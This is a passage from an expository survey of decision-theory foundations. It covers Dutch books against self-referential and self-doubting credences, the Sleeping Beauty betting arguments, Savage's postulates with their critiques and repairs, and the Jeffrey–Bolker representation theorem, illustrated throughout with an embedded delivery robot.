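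The bookie needs no inside information, only the price, which the agent chose, and the rule, which the agent may also know. But he must see the price before he chooses whether to buy or sell. If he had already committed to buying, the agent could post 0.9, which would make A false, and keep the 0.9 the bookie paid.

*Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) studies propositions that depend in this way on an agent's credence. In one example, Alice's insecure boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2. The delivery robot is in the same position, since its battery lasts only if the robot thinks it probably won't. Campbell-Moore calls a proposition undermining if being certain of it would make it false and being certain of its negation would make it true. An agent that bets at its credences is guaranteed to lose on any undermining proposition,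 whatever its credences are.

The converse theorem fails here because its proof assumes that the possibilities stay the same when the prices change. For a price of 0.3, the proof includes one possibility in which A is true and another in which A is false, but only the first can occur at that price. Obeying the axioms therefore does not protect an agent from a sure loss, and being exploitable no longer shows that the agent is irrational, since any price would have left it exploitable.

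The size of the loss still depends on the prices. The philosopher Michael Caie suggested in 2013 that an agent facing an unavoidable loss should minimize it. Suppose the agent also posts a price for not-A, while the truth of A still depends only on the price for A. If both prices are 1/2, then A is true, and the bookie can gain 1/2 by buying the ticket on A and another 1/2 by selling the worthless ticket on not-A. If the agent lowers its price for not-A to 0, it loses only 1/2 in total. The prices 1/2 and 0 break the axioms, so trying to limit losses here counts against probabilism.

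Campbell-Moore rejects Caie's proposal and concludes that such an agent should not bet at its credences. If Alice has a credence of 0.2 that she will be promoted, and knows this, she can work out that she will be promoted, and should pay anything up to 1 for the ticket. She can't raise her credence to match, because then she wouldn't be promoted. The robot can also protect itself by betting at a price that differs from its credence, since its battery depends on its credence and not on its price. This doesn't settle which credence it should have. If the event depends on the price, the agent can protect itself only by refusing to post one. Either way, de Finetti can no longer equate the agent's credence with a price at which it should be willing both to buy and to sell.

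### When the outcome settles the number of bets

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga presented in 2000, researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. When Beauty wakes, she can't tell which day it is. Halfers hold that her credence in heads should be 1/2, because the coin is fair and she has learned nothing relevant to how it landed. Thirders hold that it should be 1/3, because if the experiment were repeated many times, about a third of the wakings would follow heads.

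The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock argued for 1/3 with a Dutch book against halfers. The bookie offers Beauty one bet on Sunday and another each time she wakes:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday | −15 | +15 |
| Monday | +10 | −10 |
| Tuesday | no bet | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

Each bet is fair at a credence of 1/2, and the bookie knows no more than Beauty does, since he offers the same bet at every waking. A thirder refuses the waking bets, because their expected value is 1/3 × 10 − 2/3 × 10, or about −3.3.

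A robot could easily be in this position. If a fault makes it restart from yesterday's backup, it will face the same decision twice without remembering the first time, and it may be betting on whether there is such a fault.

Frank Arntzenius and Rachael Briggs replied that the result depends on Beauty's decision rule as well as her credence. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the outcomes the agent should expect given that she performs it. Beauty can assume that she will choose the same way at both wakings, so accepting the bet is evidence that she will lose 20 in total if the coin landed tails. A halfer therefore values the bet at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 20 = −5 and refuses it. Causal decision theory counts only what the act causes. Accepting the bet now does not cause her to accept it on the other day, so a halfer values it at 1/2 × 10 − 1/2 × 10 = 0 and is willing to accept it.

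A thirder who follows evidential decision theory has the opposite problem. Suppose that at each waking she can take a bet that loses 40 on heads and wins 10 on tails. She expects to make the same choice at every waking, and she wakes twice on tails, so she values the bet at −1/3 × 40 + 2/3 × 20 = 0. If she has also taken a fair bet on Sunday that wins 30 on heads and loses 30 on tails, she loses 10 either way. Briggs concludes that evidential decision theorists should be halfers and causal decision theorists should be thirders.

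Other authors have tried to settle the matter by arguing about the decision rule. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* agrees that an evidential halfer would refuse the bets, but objects that Beauty should follow causal decision theory. Conitzer (2017), in *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists*, describes a variant of Sleeping Beauty in which evidential decision theorists lose whether they are halfers or thirders. Philosophers have also devised Dutch books against causal decision theory.

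*Sleeping Kelly is a Thirder* (2025) instead has Beauty bet to make her wealth grow as fast as possible. Under this rule, the Kelly criterion, she stakes a fraction of her wealth each time. Two losses after tails multiply, so tails counts twice in her growth rate, and she bets as if her credence in heads were 1/3.

If an agent places each bet exactly once, and the bet affects nothing else, evidential and causal decision theory value it equally, so de Finetti did not have to choose between them. When the number of bets varies with the outcome, the bets test a credence and a decision rule together, and a sure loss doesn't show which of them is wrong. The dispute about Beauty's credence continues on other grounds. In *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, Ackermans (2026) argues from principles these halfers accept that if Beauty has a credence of 1/2 in heads while she is dreaming, she should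 lower it when she learns that the researchers have woken her today.

### When the agent is unsure of its own credences

De Finetti's agent can post its credences as prices because it knows what they are. An embedded agent may not know its present credences, and it may expect something to change them. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed that an agent's present credence in A, conditional on its future credence in A being r, should be r. This principle, called Reflection, implies that the agent's present credence in A should equal the average of its possible future credences in A, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is.

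Zollman and Dorst give an example of an agent that violates Reflection. The agent knows that it will become certain of heads if a fair coin lands heads, but that its credence in heads will stay at 0.5 if the coin lands tails. Its expected future credence in heads is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, although its present credence is 0.5. Today the bookie buys a ticket from the agent for 0.5 that pays 1 if the coin lands heads. Tomorrow he checks the agent's new price for the ticket. If it is 1, the coin has landed heads, so he does nothing more and the agent pays him 1. If it is still 0.5, the coin has landed tails, so he sells the agent two worthless tickets on heads for 0.5 each. The agent loses 0.5 either way.

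Yet it is often reasonable to violate Reflection. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) discusses the philosopher David Christensen's example of a drug that gives people a credence of 0.99 that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows she will take the drug should not expect to fly. Similarly, if the robot learns that tonight's software update will make it overconfident about its battery, it should not become more confident now.

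Briggs replies that some Dutch books reveal incoherence, as when an agent prices A at 0.4 and not-A at 0.5, while others reveal only self-doubt, the suspicion that one's beliefs are or will be incoherent. To distinguish them, Briggs holds the bets fixed and considers possibilities in which the agent has different credences. The bets at 0.4 and 0.5 lose in all of these too, but the bets in van Fraassen's Dutch book win in some of them, because they are partly about what the agent's credences will be.

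An agent that violates Reflection suspects that it will not update by conditionalization, the rule that its credence in A after learning E should equal its earlier credence in A given E. Briggs therefore requires Reflection only of agents that are certain they will conditionalize on true evidence. Other agents should correct for the error they expect. Suppose you are 90% sure that Persi, a persuasive magician, knows how a coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and either way he will convince you completely. Given that you will become certain of heads, your credence in heads should be 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, where 0.05 is the chance that he guesses and is right.

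In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla also rejects the argument for Reflection, but for a different reason. The bookie can carry out his strategy only if he is never wrong about the agent's credences. If, in the coin example, he thinks the agent's new credence is 1 when it is 0.5, he makes no second trade and the agent keeps its 0.5. Rescorla allows both the agent and the bookie to become certain of falsehoods, including falsehoods about the agent's credences. Under these conditions, an agent that obeys the axioms and conditionalizes faces no sure loss even if it violates Reflection, while an agent with any other updating rule still faces one.

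Rescorla also adopts the philosopher Anna Mahtani's objection to Briggs's test. The test counts agents as incoherent if they violate a version of Reflection restricted to agents that will know their own future credences. But this version is no more plausible than the original, since the drug could leave its victims well aware of how confident they are.

A similar dispute concerns present credences. Soshichi Uchii argued in 1973 that an agent which is wrong about its own credences is open to a Dutch book. If its credence in rain is 0.7 but it is certain that its credence is 0.6, it will bet heavily on that and lose. Rescorla answers that the bet is about the agent's credence, which could have been 0.6, so the loss is no more guaranteed than that of someone who bets on heads when the coin has landed tails.

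Zollman and Dorst trace the disagreement to the link between credences and actions. They distinguish two agents that fit the coin example. An unstable agent always knows its own credences, but it is sure today that a credence of 0.5 tomorrow would mean tails, and tomorrow it is no longer sure. A non-introspective agent never loses this knowledge, but after tails it can't tell whether its credence in heads is 0.5 or 1. The result depends on how the bookie operates:

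- If the agent posts prices, the bookie can exploit both agents in the way described above. But the non-introspective agent can also look at the price it is about to post, infer that the coin landed tails, and change the price.
- If the bookie proposes the bets, he can buy ten tickets on heads today for 5 and offer to sell one back tomorrow for 0.99. A refusal tells him that the coin landed tails, and he then offers twenty tickets for 10. Again, the non-introspective agent can learn from its own refusal and decline the second offer.
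- If the bookie must fix all his offers in advance, he can still exploit the unstable agent, but not the non-introspective one.

An agent that reliably acts on its credences, and knows that it does, can discover them by acting. Its violations of Reflection then disappear as soon as they would matter. But the violations can persist if the link between credence and action is noisy. For example, an agent might estimate its credence by drawing a few random samples from its model of the world, as some cognitive scientists think people do. If it then saw itself accept an even bet, it could not conclude that its credence was at least 0.5.

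Noise also undermines the idea of a sure loss. An agent with a credence of 0.75 in heads and 0.75 in tails would normally buy both tickets at those prices and lose 0.5. If noise sometimes makes it refuse one of them, it loses only on average, although its credences are just as incoherent. Zollman and Dorst consider judging the underlying credences without a bookie, by whether the agent would always be content to leave a decision to its future self. The non-introspective agent in the coin example meets this condition, because its credence in heads will be the same tomorrow as today unless it becomes 1, which happens only if the coin has landed heads.

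## Savage's derivation from preferences among acts

De Finetti's argument yields credences but has to assume that the agent values money linearly. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem yields utilities but takes the probabilities as given. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, gives the casino as the theorem's natural setting, because long-run frequencies fix the odds there. Bettors at a horse race have no such frequencies. Savage derived both the probabilities and the utilities from preferences alone in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

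### States, consequences and acts

In Savage's theory, a state is a description of the facts that the agent is uncertain about and that affect the result. An event is a set of states. A consequence is what the agent ends up with, including everything that matters to the agent. An act is a function from states to consequences.

Savage's main example is about making an omelet. Gaifman and Liu (2018) retell it in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory* with a man called John, whose wife has broken five good eggs into a bowl. He must decide what to do with a sixth egg, which may be rotten.

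| Act | The egg is good | The egg is rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | Six-egg omelet | No omelet, five good eggs wasted |
| Throw it away | Five-egg omelet, one good egg wasted | Five-egg omelet |
| Break it into a saucer | Six-egg omelet, saucer to wash | Five-egg omelet, saucer to wash |

Suppose the two consequences in the top row have utilities 10 and 0 for John, those in the middle row 7 and 8, and those in the bottom row 9 and 7. If his credence that the egg is good is p, the three acts have expected utilities of 10p, 8 − p and 7 + 2p. The saucer is best when p is between 1/3 and 7/8. If John chooses the saucer, we can therefore infer only that his credence is in this range, and with other utilities the range would be different. To determine both credences and utilities, Savage needed the agent's preferences among many more acts.

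### The seven postulates

1. Ordering: the agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive.
2. The sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same consequences in some states, those states make no difference to which act the agent prefers.
3. State-independence: the agent ranks consequences in the same order whichever event it supposes has occurred, unless it treats that event as impossible.
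4. Betting: if the agent would rather win a prize on one event than on another, it would do so for any other prize too.
5. Non-triviality: the agent strictly prefers some consequence to another.
6. Fine division: if the agent prefers one act to another, the states can be divided into finitely many events that are each too improbable to matter. Substituting any one consequence, however good or bad, for what either act yields in one of these events leaves the preference unchanged.
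7. Dominance: if an act is at least as good as every consequence that a second act could have, it is at least as good as the second act. The same holds for "at least as bad".

The sure-thing principle has attracted the most criticism, largely because of an example by the economist Maurice Allais. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets:

| Act | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–10 | Tickets 11–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
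| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A over B but D over C. Yet A and B differ only for the first ten tickets, and C and D differ in the same way. *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (Bradley 2015) considers the defence that the table describes the consequences too coarsely. Someone who draws ticket 1 after choosing B has nothing and also regrets turning down a certain million. If we add the regret to the description, the two choices no longer have the same structure, so preferring A and D no longer violates the principle. But more detailed consequences cause trouble elsewhere in the theory.

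### From bets to probabilities and utilities

The proof starts with bets. If John would rather bet on rain than on the egg being good, with the same prize for either bet, he regards rain as more probable. The betting postulate ensures that his choice doesn't depend on what the prize is. Comparing events this way gives a complete and transitive ranking, and two events keep their order when each is combined with a third event that overlaps neither.

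Such a ranking may still fit no probability function, as Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg showed in 1959 with a counterexample that has only five states. The fine-division postulate excludes these cases. Savage used it to show that the states can be divided into arbitrarily many events that are almost equally probable, in the sense that any r + 1 of them together are at least as probable as any r.

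These events provide a scale for measuring credence. Ten tosses of a coin that John considers fair have 1,024 equally probable sequences. If he thinks a good egg is more probable than any 716 of these sequences together, but less probable than any 717, his credence that the egg is good lies between 716/1,024 and 717/1,024, or about 0.70. Finer divisions narrow the interval, and exactly one number lies within all the intervals.

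Once every event has a probability, an act with finitely many consequences amounts to a lottery. Savage showed that the agent's preferences among these lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the agent ranks these acts by the expected value of a utility function. The dominance postulate extends the result to acts with infinitely many consequences. Fishburn notes in *Subjective Expected Utility* that this postulate also implies that utility is bounded, which Savage did not know when he wrote *The Foundations of Statistics*.

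### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage applied his postulates to every function from states to consequences, an assumption that Bradley calls the "rectangular field". The omelet table has two states and six consequences, so there are 6² = 36 functions, of which John can perform three.

Six of the 36 acts are constant, meaning they yield the same consequence in both states. Savage needs them because he compares consequences by comparing their constant acts. One of them produces a good six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu accept that John could imagine such a miracle, but the theory also requires him to rank it against real options such as washing a saucer.

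Their other example is a traveller who chooses the plane over the train and finds at the airport that the airline has cancelled the flight. "Arrived by plane" is impossible in that state, yet Savage's framework requires a constant act that yields this outcome in every state, including that one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that some critics, including Joyce, consider such nonsensical acts the main problem with Savage's result.

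We could describe the consequence more vaguely, as "arrived", but vague consequences tend to violate state-independence. Bradley would normally prefer £100 to a case of wine, but not if inflation is high. Changing the consequence to "£100 while inflation is low" solves this problem, but then a constant act has to yield "£100 while inflation is low" even when inflation is high. A consequence detailed enough to have the same value in every state usually can't occur in every state. The defence of the sure-thing principle has the same side effect, since nobody can regret turning down a certain million if it wasn't offered.

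### When utility depends on the state

The economist Robert Aumann made an objection of this kind in a 1971 letter to Savage (Aumann 1987). In his example, a man's wife is about to have an operation that she has an even chance of surviving. He would rather win $100 if she survives than win $100 if a fair coin lands heads, because money would mean little to him without her. By Savage's betting test, he considers her survival more probable than heads, although his credence in each is 1/2.

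Savage replied that a consequence is ultimately an experience, and that an experience has the same value whatever caused it. He added that impossible acts are "something like construction lines in geometry", which help with the proof even if nobody could perform them. Bradley rejects both replies. Against the first, he says that he generally prefers being amused to being sad, but not when a close friend has just died. A life insurance policy illustrates his objection to the second. The payout's value to the holder depends on whether the holder is alive, so the consequence has to be "payout and dead". The holder would then need a preference about getting "payout and dead" in states where the holder is alive, and Bradley sees no reason why rationality should require that preference to match the one for states where the holder is dead.

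State-dependent utility also undermines the uniqueness of the probabilities. Suppose an act yields x in one state and y in another. One agent gives each state probability 0.5 and has the same utility function u in both, so the act's expected utility is 0.5u(x) + 0.5u(y). A second agent gives the states probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, but its utility function is u in the first state and 3u in the second. Its expected utility is 0.75u(x) + 0.25 × 3u(y) = 0.75u(x) + 0.75u(y). This is always 1.5 times the first agent's figure, so the two agents rank all acts identically. In general, we can multiply the utilities in any state by a positive number, divide that state's probability by the same number, and rescale the probabilities to add to 1, without changing how the agent ranks acts.

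Savage's postulates don't exclude the second agent. State-independence requires the agent to rank consequences in the same order in every state, but it allows the differences in utility between them to vary. The theorem gives a unique probability function only if we also assume that utility doesn't vary with the state, and the agent's choices among acts can't confirm that assumption.

The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem in 1990 with dollars and yen. In a simplified version, a dollar is worth 100 yen in one state and 300 yen in the other, and the agent is indifferent between winning a dollar in the first state and winning a dollar in the second. If we take amounts of dollars as the consequences, Savage's method gives the states equal probabilities. If we take amounts of yen, the agent is indifferent between 100 yen in the first state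 and 300 in the second, so the first state must be three times as probable as the second (0.75 to 0.25). We can't put both currencies on one list of consequences, because 200 yen is worth more than a dollar in the first state and less in the second, which violates state-independence. Savage's theorem applies to either list separately, and the agent's credences depend on which list we choose.

Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, allow preferences to depend on events. Many probability functions then fit the same preferences, and Karni and Schmeidler select one for economic reasons. In 1983, with Karl Vind, they had proposed also asking the agent what it would prefer if the states had certain stated probabilities. Since those probabilities are known, any remaining difference between the states must come from utility. This can identify the agent's credences,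 but only from preferences that its actual choices don't reveal.

An embedded agent is especially likely to have state-dependent utilities, because some of the states concern the agent itself. A charged battery is worth a lot to the delivery robot if its motors work and nothing if they have failed. If the robot shows little interest in a bet that would win it a charge if its motors fail, it may think failure is unlikely, or it may have no use for the charge in that case.

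### States that depend on the act

Savage also assumed act-independence, which means that the agent's choice makes no difference to which state obtains. For an egg that is already good or rotten, this is reasonable. But suppose that the robot treats "the battery lasts until evening" and "the battery runs flat" as states, and chooses between full speed and low speed:

| Act | Battery lasts | Battery runs flat |
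|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 10 | 4 |
| Low speed | 8 | 2 |

Full speed is better in each state, so Savage's postulates imply that the robot should prefer it whatever the probabilities are. But if the battery has a 10% chance of lasting at full speed and a 90% chance at low speed, the expected utility is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.6 for full speed and 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.4 for low speed, so the robot should go slowly. Bradley points out that the sure-thing principle is compelling only because Savage treats an act as just an assignment of consequences to states. In Savage's theory, an act can't make a good consequence more probable by changing the probabilities of the states.

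The usual solution is to choose different states. Fishburn describes a construction in which each state specifies what would happen under every available act. The robot would then have four states: the battery would last at either speed, only at low speed, only at full speed, or at neither. Its choice of speed doesn't affect which of these is true. But the number of states grows quickly. Ten acts with five possible consequences each give 5¹⁰ states, or almost ten million.

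Causal independence between acts and states is not enough if the agent has a copy. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, each twin treats the other's choice as a state it cannot influence. Savage's theory assigns a single probability to "my twin cooperates", whichever act the agent is considering, so the agent defects, as causal decision theory recommends. Evidential decision theory uses a probability that varies with the act, which Savage's theory does not allow.

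### States that contain the agent

A state should ideally include every fact that affects the result. For the robot, this includes its own program, memory and sensor readings, since they affect its battery and allow a technician to predict its movements. If the program is deterministic, these facts also determine which corridor the robot takes.

In some states, the program leads the robot to take the long corridor. The act "take the short corridor" has to assign a consequence to these states too, even though the robot doesn't take the short corridor in them. This problem is more serious than the one about the cancelled flight, where the traveller can choose the plane in every state and only the consequence "arrived by plane" is impossible in some of them. For the robot, the act itself is incompatible with the state, so the state contains no fact about what the act leads to.

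We could leave the program out of the states as long as nothing else that matters depends on the program. But suppose the technician ran the program last night and left a fresh battery at the end of whichever corridor he expected the robot to take. The battery's location then depends on the program, and the robot's reasons for expecting the battery in a particular corridor are largely about its own program.

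Alternatively, we could assign the consequence that would have followed if the robot had taken the short corridor. To do so, we must decide which facts to hold fixed. If we hold the technician's prediction fixed, the battery is in the long corridor and the robot misses it. If we instead suppose that the program had been different, the technician predicts differently and the robot finds the battery in the short corridor. The robot's preference may depend on which supposition we use, but Savage's theory can't settle which is right because it takes the function from states to consequences as given. Treating the choice as the output of a program doesn't remove the problem, since the robot would then have to reason from a false statement about what the program outputs. If states settle which act the robot takes, assigning probabilities to them also gives the robot credences about its own choice,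 and philosophers disagree about whether an agent can have those.

### Infinitely many states

The fine-division postulate is a structural axiom, because it requires infinitely many states. John's finest division has only two states, "good" and "rotten", and a sufficiently bad consequence in either can reverse his preferences. The robot can't satisfy the postulate either, since its model distinguishes only finitely many states. Savage suggested adding an irrelevant random device, such as a wheel of fortune, and combining each state with every position of the wheel. Like the coin tosses that Halpern added to Cox's domains, the device helps only if the agent should have preferences about bets on it.

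Savage also assumed that the events form a σ-algebra, meaning that the events in any infinite sequence can be combined with "or" or "and" into a single event. He needed this to divide events exactly in half. His method splits an event into two roughly equal parts and a remainder, then repeatedly moves pieces of the remainder into the two parts, leaving a remainder at most half as large each time. Because something is left after any finite number of steps, Savage combined infinitely many pieces into one event to remove it.

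With a σ-algebra, there must be at least as many events as there are real numbers. If the states describe an endless series of coin tosses, one event is "heads comes up infinitely often". The agent must have preferences about bets on this event, although no finite record of the tosses could settle those bets. Savage called the assumption of a σ-algebra "peculiar". He had declined to require that probabilities add up over infinite sequences of events, because he thought a rational agent need not understand such a sophisticated idea, but he saw no way to complete the proof without infinite combinations of events.

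### Repairs to the theorem

Gaifman and Liu prove that the σ-algebra is unnecessary. They repeatedly split the states into a branching tree of parts and remainders, and keep the remainders small enough to gather them all into one part of an almost equal division. No step requires combining infinitely many events. The agent may then have only countably many states, which we can build by repeatedly splitting the states of a finite model. Such a model may have no event with a probability of exactly 1/2, but it has events with probabilities as close to 1/2 as we like.

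They also replace the full set of constant acts with two, a worse one with utility 0 and a better one with utility 1. Bets with these two prizes determine the agent's credences. To find the utility of "arrived by plane", suppose the traveller's credence that the flight runs is 0.8. She considers an act that yields "arrived by plane" if the flight runs and the worse prize if it doesn't. Suppose she finds this act exactly as good as a bet that yields the better prize if some event happens and the worse prize otherwise, where the event has probability 0.6 and can happen only if the flight runs. Then "arrived by plane" has utility 0.6/0.8 = 0.75, and she has not had to imagine arriving on a cancelled flight.

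This method covers only acts with finitely many consequences, which Gaifman and Liu argue is all that a theory of practical decisions needs. The two constant acts are probably available to the robot, since a parcel can arrive or fail to arrive even if the robot has broken down. But the method still requires infinitely many states, and it identifies credences correctly only if the two prizes differ in value by the same amount in every state. It also still defines every act in every state, so it removes the impossible consequences but not the acts that are incompatible with a state.

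The mathematical psychologists Duncan Luce and David Krantz went further in 1971 by letting an act be defined on only some of the states. Fishburn illustrates their theory with a trip from New York to Boston by air or bus. Flying with a given airline is an act defined only on the states relevant to flying, and taking a given bus is an act defined only on the states relevant to buses. Their theory seems to suit an embedded agent, because "take the short corridor" could be defined only on states in which the robot takes it.

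However, the theory must give a probability to the set of flying states relative to the set of all states. Luce and Krantz interpret it as the probability of an outside event, such as a coin toss that decides between plane and bus. Fishburn explains why it can't be the probability that the traveller will fly. If there is only one airline and one bus, and she prefers to fly, that probability should be 1, but the theorem requires both sets to have positive probability. Luce and Krantz also require that for every act on one set of states there be an equally good act on every other set that has positive probability. If each state settled what the robot does, there would be only one real act for each state, far too few to meet this requirement. Their theory also assumes that the agent's choice among acts on the same set of states doesn't affect the probabilities within that set. Fishburn and Michael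 Balch later gave each act its own probabilities, but they needed strong structural conditions to do so.

Some other theories work with finitely many states. *A Note on Savage's Theorem with a Finite Number of States* (Hens 1992) replaces fine division with the assumption that consequences vary continuously. A 1970 theory by Fishburn needs only two consequences that are possible in every state, but it uses lotteries with given probabilities. Fishburn observes that any theory that avoids Savage's infinite division of events needs another strong structural assumption to make its probabilities unique.

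*Savage's Theorem Under Changing Awareness* (Dietrich 2018) deals with agents whose lists of states and consequences change. For example, a planner choosing a site for a nuclear power plant on an island may fail to foresee a tsunami, or may foresee one without distinguishing the directions it could come from. Dietrich's axioms imply that the agent maximizes expected utility in each situation, and they also govern how it revises its probabilities and utilities. When new possibilities appear, the old ones keep their relative probabilities. If the planner gave probability 0.6 to calm weather and 0.4 to a storm, and then gives 0.1 to a tsunami, the first two become 0.54 and 0.36. The utilities of familiar consequences may change only in zero point and unit. Enough of the probabilities must also stay the same in every situation, and Dietrich interprets these as objective risks.

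Dietrich's theorem allows every list of states to be finite, so it fits the robot's limited memory better than Savage's does. But it doesn't determine how probable the tsunami should be when the planner first thinks of it. It also still requires the agent, in each situation, to have preferences among all the functions from its current states to its current consequences, including the constant ones.

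### Savage's small worlds

Savage did not intend his theory to apply to everything. In a passage that his son quotes in Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), he associated his approach with the proverb "Look before you leap" and the opposing view with "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." At the extreme, looking before leaping would mean choosing a plan for one's entire life in advance. Binmore reports that Savage considered it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory except in a small world, where an agent can consider every possibility beforehand.

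According to Binmore, the restriction follows from what the postulates achieve. They require only that preferences be consistent with each other, and consistent preferences can rest on wildly inaccurate beliefs. Consistency is valuable because it lets an agent check its gut feelings. The agent works out what it would think after each piece of information it might receive, then adjusts its opinions until they no longer conflict. Savage revised his own answers to Allais's example in this way when he learned that they violated the sure-thing principle. The probabilities in the theorem describe the opinions that remain after this process.

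In a large world the agent can't complete the process. It may later receive information whose implications it never examined, reconsider, and reasonably reach a conclusion its earlier probabilities would not have supported. Binmore concludes that Savage's theory is a good tool for small worlds, which include the games of game theory almost by definition, but that it doesn't show how a rational agent must reason about science or the economy.

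This reading makes the theorem easier to defend, but the agent must then choose a small world. Savage found that a simplified description of a decision can satisfy all his postulates and still yield different probabilities from a more detailed one. This can happen in the dollars and yen example because a more detailed description treats a dollar as something whose value depends on the exchange rate, rather than as a final consequence.

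An embedded agent is smaller than its world, so it can apply Savage's theory only to a small world. The question of whether the lift is working gives the robot a suitable small world if the answer does not depend on the robot's program or choices. The question of where the technician left the battery is unsuitable because the battery's location depends on the robot's program. If the robot omits its program from the states, it ignores this dependence, and if it includes the program, some of its acts have no consequence in some of the states.

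## The Jeffrey–Bolker derivation from preferences among propositions

Savage's theory is hard to apply to the robot because it treats acts, states and consequences as separate kinds of thing. An act has to assign a consequence to every state, including states in which the robot does something else. Jeffrey removed this separation in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory the agent has preferences among propositions, and acts ("the robot takes the short corridor"), states ("the lift is working") and consequences ("the parcel arrives by noon") are all propositions. The agent prefers one proposition to another if, roughly, it would rather learn that the first is true than that the second is. Bolker supplied the representation theorem in two papers, published in 1966 and 1967.

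### Desirability as an average

The desirability of a proposition is the average of the desirabilities of the ways it can be true, weighted by how probable each way is if the proposition is true. If A and B cannot both be true, then

des(A or B) = [P(A) × des(A) + P(B) × des(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, takes an example from Savage's list of consequences, a refreshing swim with friends. Suppose swimming without cramp has probability 0.45 and desirability 10, and swimming with cramp has probability 0.05 and desirability −20. The swim then has desirability (0.45 × 10 − 0.05 × 20)/0.5 = 7. The −20 is itself an average, because a swimmer with cramp may drown (a 2% chance, with desirability −1,000) or reach the shore (desirability 0). Savage treats the swim as a final consequence with a value of its own, but in Jeffrey's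 theory no proposition is final, so desirability always depends on beliefs as well as wants.

The proposition's value is the same however we divide it. Dividing the swim by weather instead of cramp also gives 7. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls this property partition invariance and thinks any reasonable theory of choice must have it. Savage's formula is reliable only if the consequences settle everything the agent cares about, which they rarely do in the small worlds where people make decisions.

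Jeffrey's theory doesn't need act-independence either. His formula uses the probability of each result given the act, so it favours low speed in the earlier battery example without redefining the states. The theory has no sure-thing principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Jeffrey's axioms do not directly conflict with the common choices in Allais's example.

### Bolker's axioms

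1. Algebra: the agent ranks every proposition in a complete, atomless Boolean algebra except the impossible one. "Atomless" means that every possible proposition divides into two narrower possible ones. "Complete" means that the algebra contains the disjunction ("or") of any collection of its propositions, even an infinite collection.
2. Ordering: the agent can compare any two propositions, and its preferences are transitive.
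3. Averaging: if A and B cannot both be true and A is better than B, then "A or B" is worse than A and better than B. If A and B are equally good, "A or B" is exactly as good as they are.
4. Impartiality: suppose that A and B are equally good, that C is better or worse than both, and that no two of the three can be true together. If "A or C" is as good as "B or C", then "A or D" is as good as "B or D" for every D that is incompatible with A and B.
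5. Continuity: suppose that a sequence of ever wider propositions has A as its limit, and that A ranks strictly between two other propositions. From some point on, the sequence stays within that range. The same holds for ever narrower propositions.

Bolker proved that preferences satisfying these axioms have a probability function and a desirability function that obey Jeffrey's formula and reproduce the ranking.

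Ordering and averaging are rationality axioms. Averaging says that if our traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok, the news that she is going to one or the other should please her less than news of Cardiff and more than news of Bangkok. This demands less than the von Neumann–Morgenstern independence axiom, which covers mixtures at any odds, because joining two propositions with "or" mixes them only at the odds set by their own probabilities. There is also a money-pump argument for averaging.

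The axiom about the algebra is structural. Its requirement of atomlessness fails Suppes's test because no finite part of an atomless algebra is atomless. Continuity passes, but only because every monotone sequence of propositions in a finite algebra eventually stops changing, so the axiom constrains preferences only in infinite algebras. Impartiality also passes, but it is much harder to defend as a requirement of rationality.

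### What impartiality does

Impartiality lets us compare probabilities using only preferences. *Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2022) gives the example of Eve, who has sent a paper to a journal and cares only about the decision, not about which editor makes it. "Alice rejects the paper" and "Bob rejects the paper" are therefore equally bad for her. To find out which she thinks is more probable, we join each with "or" to the good news "the journal accepts the paper".

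Suppose acceptance has probability 0.2 and desirability 10, rejection by Alice has probability 0.2, rejection by Bob has probability 0.3, and both rejections have desirability 0. Then "acceptance, or rejection by Alice" has desirability 0.2 × 10/0.4 = 5, while "acceptance, or rejection by Bob" has desirability 0.2 × 10/0.5 = 4. Eve prefers the first because rejection by Bob is more probable and so lowers the average more. She would be indifferent only if the two rejections were equally probable. Impartiality requires this test for equal probability to give the same answer whichever third proposition we use in place of acceptance, much as Savage's betting postulate requires that the choice between two bets not depend on the prize.

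Broome points out that this explanation is circular. The test works because desirability is a probability-weighted average, which is what the theorem is supposed to prove. Jeffrey wrote frankly that "The axiom is there because we need it." Savage's betting postulate has the same defect.

An agent can satisfy averaging without impartiality. Suppose A and B both have desirability 0. The agent gives them equal weight when it averages them with something better, but gives A twice as much weight as B when it averages them with something worse. Let C have desirability 10, D have desirability −10, and both have the same weight as B. Then "A or C" and "B or C" both have desirability 5, but "A or D" has desirability of about −3.3 and "B or D" has −5. Every disjunction lies between its disjuncts, as averaging requires, yet no single probability function fits them all. The objection that confidence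 in A shouldn't depend on what "or" joins it to assumes that the weights are degrees of confidence.

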